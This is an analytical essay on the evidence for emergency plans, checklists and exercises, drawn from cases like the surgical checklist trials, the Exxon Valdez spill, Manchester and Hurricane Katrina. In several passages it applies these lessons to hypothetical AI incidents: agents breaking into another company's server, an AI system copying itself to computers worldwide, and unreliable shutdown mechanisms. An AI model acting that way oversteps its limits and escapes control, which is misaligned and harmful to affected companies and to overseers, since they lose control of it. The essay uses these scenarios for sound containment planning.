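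These changes had visible effects in 2020. South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January, and on 4 February its regulators used the emergency power to approve a commercial test. By 12 March, when Britain gave up testing and tracing most people with mild symptoms, South Korea was testing more than 10,000 people a day. By the end of 2021 it had reported about 110 Covid-19 deaths per million people, while Britain had reported more than 2,000. (Most of South Korea's deaths came in 2022, after it had vaccinated most of its population.)

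Capacity is a better explanation for this difference than the index rankings or the existence of a plan. The index also ranked South Korea near the top in 2019, at ninth, and both countries had plans. South Korea's 2016 testing law led to an approved test within about two weeks of the first case, and the test made it possible to find and isolate infected people. British officials didn't have enough tests and tracers to follow South Korea's approach in March 2020, and even a perfect plan for it would not have changed that.

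Experience seems to have mattered mainly because it produced that capacity. British officials also learned from the Cygnus exercise what they lacked, but nobody had died and the report stayed out of public view until 2020, whereas South Korean politicians had to answer for 38 deaths from MERS. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward spending after a disaster but not before it suggests why a real outbreak might lead governments to spend more than an exercise would. Experience may also have had a direct effect, by making South Koreans who had lived through MERS quicker to wear masks and more willing to accept intrusive tracing.

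A comparison of two countries can't separate these explanations. In South Korea the outbreak, the new laws, the extra staff, the revised plans and the public's memory all came together. The countries also differed in ways that had little to do with preparation. Britain is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed, so both could control arrivals, but the virus entered Britain from many places at once in early 2020. Obesity, which Bollyky and colleagues link to a higher risk of death among infected people, is much more common in Britain.

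People also tend to pick examples like South Korea because they did well, and then credit whatever the country did beforehand. New Zealand, Australia and Iceland had some of the lowest mortality ratios in the study by Ledesma and colleagues, though none had suffered a large outbreak of MERS or the related disease SARS. A fairer test would compare every country that had a serious outbreak of either disease, including those that did badly against Covid-19, with similar countries that had no such outbreak. That test would still include only a handful of countries, most of them in East Asia.

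## When does a written plan help, and when does it fail?

The best evidence that a document can improve an emergency response comes from simulator studies in which doctors gave people a checklist for one emergency and took it away for the next. Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence because they can't separate the effect of a plan from the effects of everything that came with it. But the simulator studies tested short checklists for well-understood problems, and most emergency plans are much longer and cover problems that are less well understood.

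### Checklists for a crisis in the operating room

Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding during surgery are common across a large hospital but can be rare for any one surgeon or nurse. Staff have only minutes to remember steps they may not have carried out for years. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) tested whether written lists of those steps would help.

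One study tested checklists with operating teams from a teaching hospital and two community hospitals. According to HealthDay's *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises*, 17 teams went through 106 simulated crises. Each team had a set of checklists for half of its crises, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest. Because every team worked both ways, differences in skill between teams could not explain the result.

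In a trial funded by AHRQ, the US health research agency, teams responding to medical crises missed 23% of the critical steps when working from memory and 6% when using checklists, a reduction of almost three-quarters. The crises included cardiac arrest, severe allergic reactions, and bleeding followed by an irregular heartbeat (AHRQ, 2013).

A gain of this size matters most when a response has many steps. Suppose a response has ten critical steps, and a team is equally likely to miss each one, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all ten is about 7% from memory (0.77¹⁰) and 54% with a checklist (0.94¹⁰). Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these figures are rough.

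The trial had no real patients, so it measured how teams performed rather than patient outcomes. The measure also favored the checklists, because the researchers counted how often teams followed the kind of best practice the checklists were meant to prompt. But doctors already had good evidence for those practices, so missing fewer of them should help real patients too.

Other conditions were also favourable. Experts had already worked out the right treatment, the teams had the skills to give it, and the checklists were in the room, so people only needed a reminder of what to do. A developer could write a similar checklist for cutting off an AI agent's access to its tools, because its engineers know how to do that or can find out, but not for an incident where nobody has yet worked out the right steps.

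### When Ontario's hospitals had to report using a checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, the best-known checklist in medicine, has a more mixed record. Staff go through its 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, at set points in an operation. Its purpose is to prevent errors in everyday surgery, so it is not an emergency plan, but its history shows what can happen when a document that did well in a study becomes official policy.

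In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths and complications fell sharply after hospitals introduced the surgical checklist. WHO estimated that using it worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

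| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2009 study | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Complications, 2009 study | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither of the changes in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklists may still have helped. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which excludes the near-halving in the 2009 study but includes reductions large enough to be worthwhile. If the fall in the death rate was real and the checklists caused it, they saved about 60 people in three months.

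The two studies' results may differ because staff in Ontario ticked the boxes on the checklist without properly using it. The hospitals reported using checklists in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose checklist was complete, and did not fall among the others. The checklist is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because staff are most likely to skip it when an operation is urgent and the patient is in danger.

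Training may matter more than the checklist. Nearly all of the Ontario hospitals ran some educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a wider set of checklists that covered care from before the operation until the patient went home. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that outcomes in the 2009 study improved even though staff did not complete every item. Some doctors therefore suspect that the benefit came from a change in how people worked together, and that the checklist mainly helped by prompting that change.

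Some people also argue that staff are more willing to use a document they have adapted to their own workplace. The Ontario data provide little evidence either way, because only nine of the 92 hospitals that gave the researchers a copy of their checklist had customised it. Results did not differ much between versions. Hospitals that adopted a checklist early were presumably keener, but they did no better than the rest.

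The 2009 study may have overstated the benefit. Staff at its hospitals knew that researchers were watching, which tends to make people more careful with or without a checklist. The study also had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed. And if thousands of hospitals introduce a checklist, death rates will fall by chance at some of them, and those hospitals are more likely to publish. Urbach and colleagues avoided this publication problem by including almost every hospital in the province. But they also lacked a comparison group, and they took complications from administrative records, which are less accurate than patients' charts. Canadian supporters of the checklist, one of whom had helped introduce it in every province, objected to the method in a reply published by Longwoods and feared that the article would harm patients.

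I would have little confidence in my reading of this evidence without a randomised comparison, and in 2014 Urbach and colleagues knew of none that had shown a benefit.

The most likely explanation is that the 2009 study overstated the benefit and that Ontario's hospitals also got less out of the checklist than they could have. In any case, a reported usage rate of 98% gave the government very little evidence about whether patients were safer.

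### Plans written to reassure

In a review of *Mission Improbable*, Guillén (2001) sets out why Lee Clarke, a sociologist, calls many plans for the worst disasters "fantasy documents". The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Some organisations do things that could cause a catastrophe, such as shipping oil or running nuclear power stations. Regulators, courts and the public want assurance that these organisations could cope with one.
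2. Nobody knows how to cope well with the worst catastrophes. Engineers can build huge oil tankers, but techniques for cleaning up a huge spill are primitive, and there is little experience to learn from.
3. The organisation has to produce a plan anyway. Its experts make the plan plausible by treating the catastrophe as a larger version of something familiar. Electricity companies, for example, based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for storms.
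4. The people who need reassurance hardly ever see the plan in use, so they judge it by how convincing it looks.

Clarke concludes that such plans work mainly as persuasion, which does not require a conspiracy. Guillén stresses that in Clarke's account the plans come out of conflicts between companies, regulators, local governments, courts and protest groups. Some of the plans are absurd. In the early 1980s, members of Congress examined the US Postal Service's plan for operating after a nuclear war and asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

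The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Doctors know how to treat a cardiac arrest, so a checklist for it is not a fantasy, even if a hospital also shows it to inspectors. Among AI incidents, revoking an agent's passwords is more like treating a cardiac arrest, while recovering control of an AI system that has copied itself to computers around the world is more like responding to the giant oil spill.

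### The oil-spill plan for Prince William Sound

The Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Clarke (1989), in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, examined the plan that applied most directly, a 248-page document from Alyeska, a company that seven oil companies had set up to run the Alaska pipeline. Perhaps two-thirds of the plan was maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted that Alyeska include a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill. Alyeska covered it in about two pages and called such a spill highly unlikely.

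| | Alyeska's large-spill scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Floating barriers around the ship | In place within 5 hours | In place after at least 35 hours |
| Weather | Light winds and low waves | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles per hour |
| Coordination | Every organisation knows its role | Confusion over who could make decisions |
| Result | 5% of the oil remains in the environment | Oil on almost 1,100 miles of shoreline within two weeks |

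The only barge that could carry the barriers (called booms) was awaiting replacement, and workers had unloaded its 7,000 feet of boom. Reloading the boom delayed the barge by ten hours. Alyeska also meant to spray dispersants, chemicals that break up oil, but only 4,000 gallons were on hand, and an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000.

Much of this fits the idea of a fantasy document. Alyeska wrote the large-spill scenario because regulators demanded it, assumed nearly ideal conditions, and got the plan approved. Clarke argues that greed alone does not explain this, because the state's regulators and the Coast Guard had also grown complacent.

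The case shows that Alyeska's plan was bad, but not whether a good one was possible. Some of the people involved thought that a faster response could have contained the oil during the two calm days. Clarke doubts it, because the slick was probably too large for any amount of boom. If Clarke is right, better planning would mainly have helped everyone see that prevention was the only real protection. But if a faster response could have worked, an inspection of the barge or a surprise drill might have saved much of the coast.

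Later oil-spill plans had similar faults. The campaign group PEER found that BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the sensitive local wildlife, which suggests that someone copied parts of it from an Arctic plan.

### Plans that nobody follows

A plan can also fail in an emergency that people know how to handle. In *Disaster Response* (1989), the emergency physician Erik Auf der Heide describes the "paper plan syndrome", the tendency to believe that completing a written plan makes an organisation prepared. He calls planning an illusion unless the plan rests on valid assumptions about how people behave, takes account of other organisations, comes with the necessary resources, and is known to and accepted by the people who will use it.

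Many plans did not meet these conditions. The Disaster Research Center studied 29 mass-casualty disasters in the 1970s. In most of them, responders did not follow the plan to any great extent. They used the communications plan in 21% of the disasters and moved casualties as planned in fewer than half. Key people often did not understand the plan or know their part in it. One hospital administrator opened the plan after a disaster and read that staff should take all the victims to wards on the fourth floor. The hospital had two slow, old lifts, so the administrator abandoned the plan.

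That decision was probably right, so departures from a plan are weak evidence about the quality of a response. The study shows that written plans had little direct influence on what people did, but not whether the patients would have done better if the staff had followed the plans, or whether people had learned something useful while writing them.

Plans often go wrong because their authors imagine a more orderly disaster than the one that arrives. Auf der Heide (2006), in *The Importance of Evidence-Based Disaster Planning*, compared seven common assumptions with what researchers had found in the field. Three of them concern hospitals:

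| What planners assume | What researchers found | What planners should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances will bring in the casualties | Most come by car, taxi, bus or police vehicle, or on foot | Tell the public how to move injured people, and ask hospitals whom they have received |
| Officials at the scene will warn the hospital | The first news usually comes from arriving patients or the media | Rely at first on staff already in the building, and let them activate and change the plan |
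| The worst injured will arrive first | The least injured often arrive first and fill the beds | Keep some beds free |

An AI developer may make an assumption much like the second one. Its plan may begin with an alert from its own monitoring system, but the first news could instead be a phone call from the company whose server the agents have entered. If the plan allows only a director to declare an incident, the person who takes that call can't do much about it.

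Planners also tend to expect panic. In a survey of 354 residents of a county in Delaware, 84% thought that panic was a major problem in disasters. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) reports that the Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found panic to be of very little practical importance. People usually helped each other, and it was harder to persuade them to leave than to keep them calm. Officials who fear panic may delay a warning, and the delay can be deadly. When the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky caught fire in 1977, comedians in the room where most of the victims died kept performing after the fire was announced, and some people seemed more anxious to prevent panic than to get everyone out.

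These findings come mainly from American disasters with physical injuries, so the particular assumptions don't apply directly to AI. But an AI developer can use the same method by listing the assumptions in its plan and comparing them with records of real incidents.

### What else decides the outcome

Even a good plan is only one influence on how an emergency turns out. Eriksson and McConnell (2011), in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, argue that successful planning does not guarantee a successful response, and that poor planning does not always lead to a poor one. Kerstin Eriksson's thesis, *Preparing for Preparedness* (2010), summarises five other influences. Taken together, they imply that a plan is most likely to help under these conditions:

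- The emergency is familiar enough for planners to have predicted its main features.
- The leaders can still make sensible decisions under stress.
- The organisation's goals, structure and resources support what the plan asks of it.
- Volunteers and outside organisations act in ways that fit with the plan, although its authors could not have included all of them.
- Political conflict does not undermine the people in charge.

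Eriksson and McConnell reached their conclusions by argument, without measuring how much each influence matters. But Storm Gudrun, which Eriksson studied, illustrates the first condition. In January 2005, it blew down 75 million cubic metres of trees in Sweden and cut off power to 340,000 homes. Officials in one municipality did not use a preparedness group's plans. The group had not passed on its knowledge to the people who responded, and its plans did not fit the situation. The responders instead did what they had done in a flood half a year earlier.

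Eriksson and McConnell are less critical than Clarke of plans that reassure, and regard calming public fears as a legitimate purpose of planning. But this purpose can conflict with the operational one. A plan reassures readers more easily if it looks complete and certain, while responders need to know where it is likely to fail. Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, call for more realistic plans that account for the organisation's own weaknesses as well as outside threats. Eriksson's thesis acknowledges that few leaders want to publish such a document, and that publishing it could sometimes create new risks. An AI developer, for example, would have good reason not to disclose publicly which of its shutdown mechanisms is unreliable, though it could still tell its own engineers.

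### Are the critics looking only at failures?

Critics of planning draw many of their examples from disasters that went badly. Suppose plans work in 80 of 100 emergencies, and researchers write about 5% of the successes and 80% of the failures. They will publish 4 accounts of plans that worked and 16 of plans that failed. Someone who read all 20 would conclude that plans fail 80% of the time, when the real figure is 20%.

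The Exxon Valdez case is open to this objection because Clarke studied it after it had become notorious. The study of 29 disasters is less open to it, because the Disaster Research Center was looking for common patterns in emergency medical care. But all 29 were major disasters, so an accident that a good plan had kept small would not have been among them.

Defenders of planning can also reply that these cases discredit only bad plans. The critics partly agree. Auf der Heide thinks written plans are very important, and according to Guillén, Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. But this defence is weak if people decide which plans were bad only after seeing them fail. Eriksson similarly argues that a plan that failed in one emergency might have worked in every other, and that one success may have been luck.

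A fair test of a plan would judge it before the emergency. Alyeska's plan would have failed such a test, because anyone could have read its assumptions about the weather or inspected the barge. Britain's influenza strategy would also have failed if a reviewer had asked what it offered against a different virus. If bad plans are easy to recognise and still common, the problem lies largely with the people who approve them. Regulators who want a plan on file have little reason to reject a bad one, and the same could happen with the safety frameworks that AI developers publish.

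### Do plans make people overconfident or rigid?

A useless plan wastes the time spent writing it, but a plan is worse than none if it leads people to neglect prevention or follow instructions that no longer make sense. Guillén notes that Clarke sometimes suggests that fantasy documents change nothing and sometimes that they reduce vigilance. Guillén suspects that they do reduce vigilance, but wants better evidence.

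There were signs of overconfidence in Alaska. Alyeska had once employed a group whose only job was to prepare for and respond to spills, but in the early 1980s it gave its response team other primary duties. A Coast Guard vice-admiral's reaction to news of the spill was "That's impossible", because "we have the perfect system". But the plan may not have caused this overconfidence. Clarke suggests that 12 years without a catastrophic spill had produced a false sense of security, which could also have happened at an organisation with no plan. To test whether plans themselves cause complacency, researchers would have to check whether organisations cut spending on prevention after adopting a plan, compared with similar organisations without one.

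The evidence that plans make people too rigid is also indirect. Swedish Defence University's *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach* (2024) describes research by Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic, who found that crisis managers judge their success largely by how well they followed set rules and procedures. Managers who judge themselves this way might stick to a plan for too long, but the finding doesn't show that they respond worse. In the 29 American disasters, the problem was the opposite, and people mostly ignored their plans.

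In Alaska, the response was slow because officials waited for permission. One person close to the case compared them to an airline pilot who loses an engine and radios the chief executive to ask what to do. Under Alyeska's smaller scenario, crews would have protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay with booms within six hours, but no major organisation did so for several days. Local fishers pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay. Clarke blames too much organisation, but the fishers also had more to lose than the officials and needed nobody's approval.

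A plan can reduce this danger if it gives responders the authority to depart from it. McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues argue in *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management* that responders need both planning and improvisation, because disasters change quickly and planners can't foresee everything. Writing down the routine steps may make improvisation easier, because responders can then give more attention to whatever is new.

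### What a useful document looks like

The best-supported feature of a good plan is that people have it in front of them while they act. Arriaga and colleagues tested this directly and found a large gain. The plan therefore has to be short enough to use under pressure. No study described here compared a short plan with a long one for the same emergency, but Eriksson's thesis lists excessive length as one reason plans go unused. Alyeska's 248-page plan did not prevent basic gaps in the company's equipment.

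Plans need testing because some problems, such as the empty barge and the slow lifts, don't show up on paper. Ontario's experience suggests that a ticked box is a poor substitute for watching people use the document. It is harder to test in a trial whether a plan's assumptions are realistic, but planners can check them against past emergencies, as Auf der Heide's comparisons show. The case for naming who has authority rests mainly on examples such as the one in Alaska, but doing so takes little effort, and without it everybody may wait for somebody else to act.

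A written plan for a developer whose agents have broken into another company's server at two in the morning might fit on one page. It would authorize the engineer on duty to cut the agents' network access without asking a director. It would list the commands for doing so, name the records to save, and explain what to do if the first method fails. It would also include phone numbers for the engineer's deputy and an outside contact for reporting the break-in. Before relying on the plan, the developer could hand it to an engineer who had never seen it, start harmless agents on a test system, and time how long the engineer takes to stop them.

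## Do rehearsals, relationships and capacity matter more than the document?

Rehearsals and good working relationships probably improve an emergency response, but nobody has shown that they matter more than a written plan. In the response to Hurricane Katrina, the clearest failure, planners had identified what was missing, but nobody supplied it.

### Eisenhower's claim

Eisenhower made his remark about plans and planning on 14 November 1957, according to the Eisenhower Library. He was speaking to the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of mostly business executives who would take government posts in a national emergency. *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (Hely, 2019) retells the story he used to illustrate the remark. Before the First World War, American officers trained on maps of Alsace-Lorraine, a region between France and Germany. Reformers decided the region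 was irrelevant to American forces and switched to maps of the United States. A few years later the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine.

The story supports only part of the remark. It shows that people predict emergencies badly, so a plan for a particular emergency may be useless. But nothing in it shows that planning helped anybody and, if anything, officers who had studied the old maps were lucky to have prepared for the right place.

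Planning could still improve a response even if everyone threw the plan away afterwards:

- People learn about the problem, such as which decisions will be urgent and which systems depend on each other.
- They meet the people they will have to work with.
- They discover missing staff, tools or authority while there is still time to get them.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If learning matters most, people who took part in the planning should do better than colleagues who didn't. If meeting matters most, agencies whose staff know each other should coordinate better than agencies that have the same plan but whose staff have never met. If the main benefit is finding gaps, planning should help only if someone then fills them.

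### What studies of exercises measure

Much of the research on the planning process concerns exercises. In a 2017 scoping review, Skryabina and colleagues analysed 86 studies of exercises for health workers, 65 of them from the United States. Straight after an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures, felt more confident, and better understood their own and their partners' roles. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency, so the reviewers could not tell whether the gains lasted or led to a better response.

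Later reviews have not filled this gap. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) screened 6,883 titles and found 22 articles that met its criteria, none of them a randomised trial. Nine of the 22 reported no action afterwards to improve the response, and the reviewers suspect that organisers often treat the exercise as the goal. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) still describes the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research.

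The quantitative evidence on exercises often consists of participants' opinions. In *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*, Carlström, Berlin and colleagues pooled the answers of 477 people, mostly from public services in Norway and Sweden, who had taken part in exercises with other organisations. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they mildly agreed on average that they had learned something (3.54) and that the exercise was useful in real emergencies (3.64). These ratings are weak evidence of skill, because an overly easy exercise could raise people's confidence without making them better at the job.

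Exercises are better at revealing faults in a plan, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on participants' opinions of themselves. Ledbury and colleagues give the example of somebody who only pretends to fetch the key to a cupboard during an exercise, and who may find out in a real emergency that nobody knows where the key is. Similarly, an engineer who says "I would now revoke the agents' passwords" in a tabletop exercise, without checking that the command works, could find out during an incident that it doesn't.

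### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Local health workers had held two exercises two months earlier, so researchers had a rare chance to study an emergency that came soon after a rehearsal. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. Exercise Socrates simulated, in real time, a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Both used a draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take.

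*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. It compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had not. The first four rows of the table give average ratings, where higher is better.

| | Took part in an exercise | Did not take part |
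|---|---|---|
| How well their training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Their organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Said they had followed the plan | 79% | 79% |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. People who had rehearsed felt better prepared, but they did not rate their own or their organisation's performance clearly higher.

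The researchers nevertheless call their results "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, which is too strong a claim for a survey in which people judged themselves. But the survey doesn't show that the exercises failed. With groups this small, it would usually miss a real difference of less than about half a point. Staff who had rehearsed also helped colleagues who hadn't, so both groups may have benefited from the exercises. Comparing hospitals that rehearsed with hospitals that didn't would avoid that problem.

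The interviews are more persuasive than the ratings because people described particular decisions. Exercise Socrates had shown that hospitals could cope with the patient numbers in the draft plan for the first two hours. That gave managers the confidence to use the plan on the night, and ambulance controllers didn't have to ring each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. One responder had learned to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to surgery. Staff had also fixed some simple problems with the blood supply.

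In these accounts the exercise helped largely by making a document usable, which doesn't fit Eisenhower's contrast between plans and planning. Another responder panicked for a couple of minutes, then found an action card and fell into "training mode". The responder may have needed the card to recall the training, which in turn probably made the card more useful.

The real-time exercise, Socrates, seems to have helped more people than the discussion exercise, Elsa. Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who attended Elsa. The numbers are small and some people attended both, but the result makes sense because most respondents had hands-on roles and Elsa was mainly for commanders.

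The study covers only the health services, and other parts of the response went badly. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena, although Manchester's emergency services had rehearsed a terrorist attack together a year earlier.

### New York's lost operations centre

On 11 September 2001, staff evacuated New York City's emergency operations centre at 7 World Trade Center after the attack, and the building collapsed late that afternoon. Yet the city kept managing the response without a break through the worst of the crisis, according to SSRC's *Strength of a City*, an essay on the attack from the perspective of disaster research.

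Officials worked from temporary sites and within days opened a larger centre at Pier 92, on the Hudson River. They were partly lucky that some of the equipment was already there, because the city had planned to use the pier on 12 September to rehearse handing out medicine after a biological attack.

The city had lost its best equipment and much of its communications, and its worst-case plans had not foreseen an attack on this scale. But the centre's staff were alive, and they still knew what an operations centre had to do and whom to call at other agencies. The city could also use a large pier, equipment for the exercise, and help from the state and federal governments. Knowledge and relationships allowed people to improvise, but they also needed a building and computers.

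In *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, Kendra and Wachtendorf describe planning and preparedness as the backbone of a response, and say that creativity helps organisations adapt that response. They admire improvisation but don't treat it as a replacement for planning.

The same day also showed that a document can't make up for poor relationships between agencies. Two months earlier, the mayor had signed a directive that set out which agency would lead in each kind of emergency, but it didn't end the years-long rivalry between the police and fire departments. The 9/11 Commission found that the response still lacked the unified command and integrated communications that the directive called for.

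One city's experience is weak evidence that agencies which know each other coordinate better. New York is rich and has enormous emergency services, so it might have recovered quickly even if the staff had been strangers. Mapping who worked with whom after an attack doesn't help much either. *From bureaucratic machines to inter-organizational networks* (Gil-Garcia, Pardo and Sayogo, 2016) describes the World Trade Center response as a network of organisations. Such a network might show police and ambulance crews in constant contact, but they might have talked just as much if they had never met before the attack, because each needed the other.

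A better test would record contacts between agencies before an emergency. Researchers could then compare pairs that had met before with pairs that had the same need to cooperate but hadn't met. They would also have to measure whether agencies received messages in time and acted on them, since frequent contact can be a sign of confusion.

The evidence that exercises can create working relationships is somewhat better. Carlström and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Ronald Perry in which police officers at first had little confidence in how the fire department organised itself, and ambulance staff had only a vague idea of how the police were managed. Both the confidence and the understanding improved after the agencies exercised together.

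### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

Thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, officials rehearsed for almost the same disaster. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs describes the rehearsal in *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of its 2006 report on Katrina.

Planners became alarmed in 1998, when Hurricane Georges turned away from the city at the last moment. Louisiana asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for money in August 2000, but the exercise did not take place until July 2004. FEMA then gave the planners so little time that they held the exercise first and wrote the plan from its results, reversing the usual order. Pam is therefore an unusually good test of Eisenhower's idea, because almost everything officials gained from it came from the planning process.

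More than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies and volunteer groups spent a week working through an imaginary hurricane that flooded New Orleans. In the scenario, 200,000 to 300,000 people needed evacuation after the storm, the flood trapped hospital patients, and generators ran out of fuel. Hospitals had the same problems in Katrina, but fewer people needed evacuation afterwards than in the scenario. The forecast of 67,000 deaths was also far too high. Katrina killed more than 1,500 people, according to the committee's executive summary, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The storm passed about 15 miles east of the city, and most residents had already left.

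The participants understood the problem well, but understanding it did not produce the things they needed:

| What planners learned | What happened in Katrina |
|---|---|
| The state must position food and water in advance | The Louisiana National Guard used lessons from Pam to do this |
| Rescuers should take people to high ground, then to medical centres for sorting | Crews rescued thousands this way, but left many on dry ground for days without food, water or transport |
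| Agencies need 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall | No level of government arranged the buses |
| Floods will trap patients in hospitals and nursing homes | Planners had found no solution |

Even 600 buses with 50 seats each could have moved only 30,000 people at a time, so each bus would have needed seven to ten trips to move everyone in the scenario. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. At a workshop in late July 2005, a month before Katrina, participants reported that transport planning was less than 10% done.

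Planning might have been further along if the follow-up had happened on time. FEMA postponed a session in September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. The committee also blames Louisiana for not paying the bill itself. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August 2005, two days before the hurricane struck.

Funding alone can't explain what went wrong, because a workshop would not have supplied drivers. The Hurricane Pam exercise exposed the driver shortage, as Exercise Cygnus later exposed gaps in Britain's pandemic preparations, but it didn't give anyone both the responsibility and the budget to fix it.

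Pam contributed little to the best part of the response to Katrina, the evacuation. Officials evacuated 1.3 million people in less than two days, nearly all on interstate highways, according to Roads & Bridges' *Contra Productive*. They used contraflow, reversing the incoming lanes so that all traffic left the city. *LSU Engineering Professor Recalls Inception of Contraflow Design Prior to Katrina* (Haydel, 2025) credits the method to Brian Wolshon, an engineer at Louisiana State University. Pam's organisers had cut pre-storm evacuation from the exercise to save money, because the state and other studies had already covered it.

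Contraflow worked during Hurricane Katrina because officials had used it in an earlier evacuation and then changed the plan. Drivers had sat in long traffic jams when they fled Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, and a state task force identified the causes. *Evacuation Efforts* reports that these included drivers relying too much on routes to the west and a poor system for feeding cars into the reversed lanes. The roads, barriers and police were also already in place, and most families used their own cars.

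*Incrementalism before the storm* (Kiefer and Montjoy, 2006) contrasts the relatively successful evacuation of New Orleans by private vehicle before Hurricane Katrina with the failure to provide for people who could not or would not leave on their own. About 112,000 people had no car. Both groups lived in the same city, under the same officials, and faced the same storm, so differences in wealth or competence between governments can't explain the contrast. Car owners mainly needed open roads, while the others needed buses and drivers that nobody had provided. This is some of the best evidence that capacity can decide the outcome, although moving people without cars was also a harder task.

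Pam was still worth holding. Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran the exercise, told senators it had saved lives. Beriwal had an interest in saying so, but FEMA's former head of response, Eric Tolbert, also thought the response would have gone worse without it. The Senate committee agreed that Pam improved the response and criticised officials for applying too few of its lessons.

### Does the process beat the document?

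The first half of Eisenhower's remark is false if taken literally. Surgical teams in the checklist trials missed fewer steps when they had the checklist in front of them, and Manchester's health services used a draft plan to distribute casualties. FEMA staff also used Pam's unfinished plan. The night manager of the national coordination centre read it the day before Katrina struck and found several federal tasks that nobody had started. By then it was too late for some of them, but the plan had preserved a list that people had forgotten or never seen.

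The process of planning may matter more than the written plan. But organisations that plan carefully also tend to write better documents, rehearse more, know their neighbours and buy equipment, so researchers studying real emergencies can rarely tell which of these improved the response.

There may be no general answer, because the value of each component depends on the others. Suppose a response works only if people know what to do, can reach whoever they need, and have the right equipment, and that these three conditions are independent. Suppose also that a good plan raises the chance that people know what to do from 50% to 90%, and that they have a 90% chance of reaching whoever they need.

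| Chance of having the equipment | Success without the plan | Success with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 73% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% |

The plan is equally good in both rows of this invented example, but it adds 32 percentage points in the first and fewer than 4 in the second. Someone who studied only badly equipped organisations would conclude that plans are nearly worthless. Likewise, extra equipment adds little if nobody knows how to use it. An organisation should therefore usually work on whichever component is weakest.

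Exercises could separate these effects better than disasters can. An AI developer could randomly assign its on-call teams to receive a written plan, a rehearsal, both or neither. If rehearsed teams without a plan stopped the simulated agents sooner than unrehearsed teams with one, the result would support Eisenhower's view for that task. The developer could then repeat the test after giving half the teams in each group a single command that cuts off every agent. If the differences between the groups disappeared among teams with the command, providing it would be more useful than further planning.

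### What happens when people leave

When staff leave, an organisation loses their knowledge and relationships but keeps its documents. If a fifth of the staff at each of two organisations leave every year, 51% of those who took part in a joint exercise will still be in post after three years (0.8³). If each participant got to know one counterpart at the other organisation, both people will still be there in only about 26% of pairs (0.51²). English health services must hold a major live exercise every three years, so at this rate of turnover about half of the participants would have left before the next one.

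This happened quickly after the Hurricane Pam exercise. Sean Fontenot, the state planner who had helped design it, left to work for the contractor in May 2005, three months before Katrina. Tolbert had also left FEMA. As Katrina approached, the federal official in charge of the response in Louisiana placed some of the contractor's employees in the emergency centres, partly to remind people what they had agreed to during the exercise.

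People who stay also forget their training. The responder in Manchester who panicked and then found the action card did not know whether the training would have worked as well if the incident had happened six months later.

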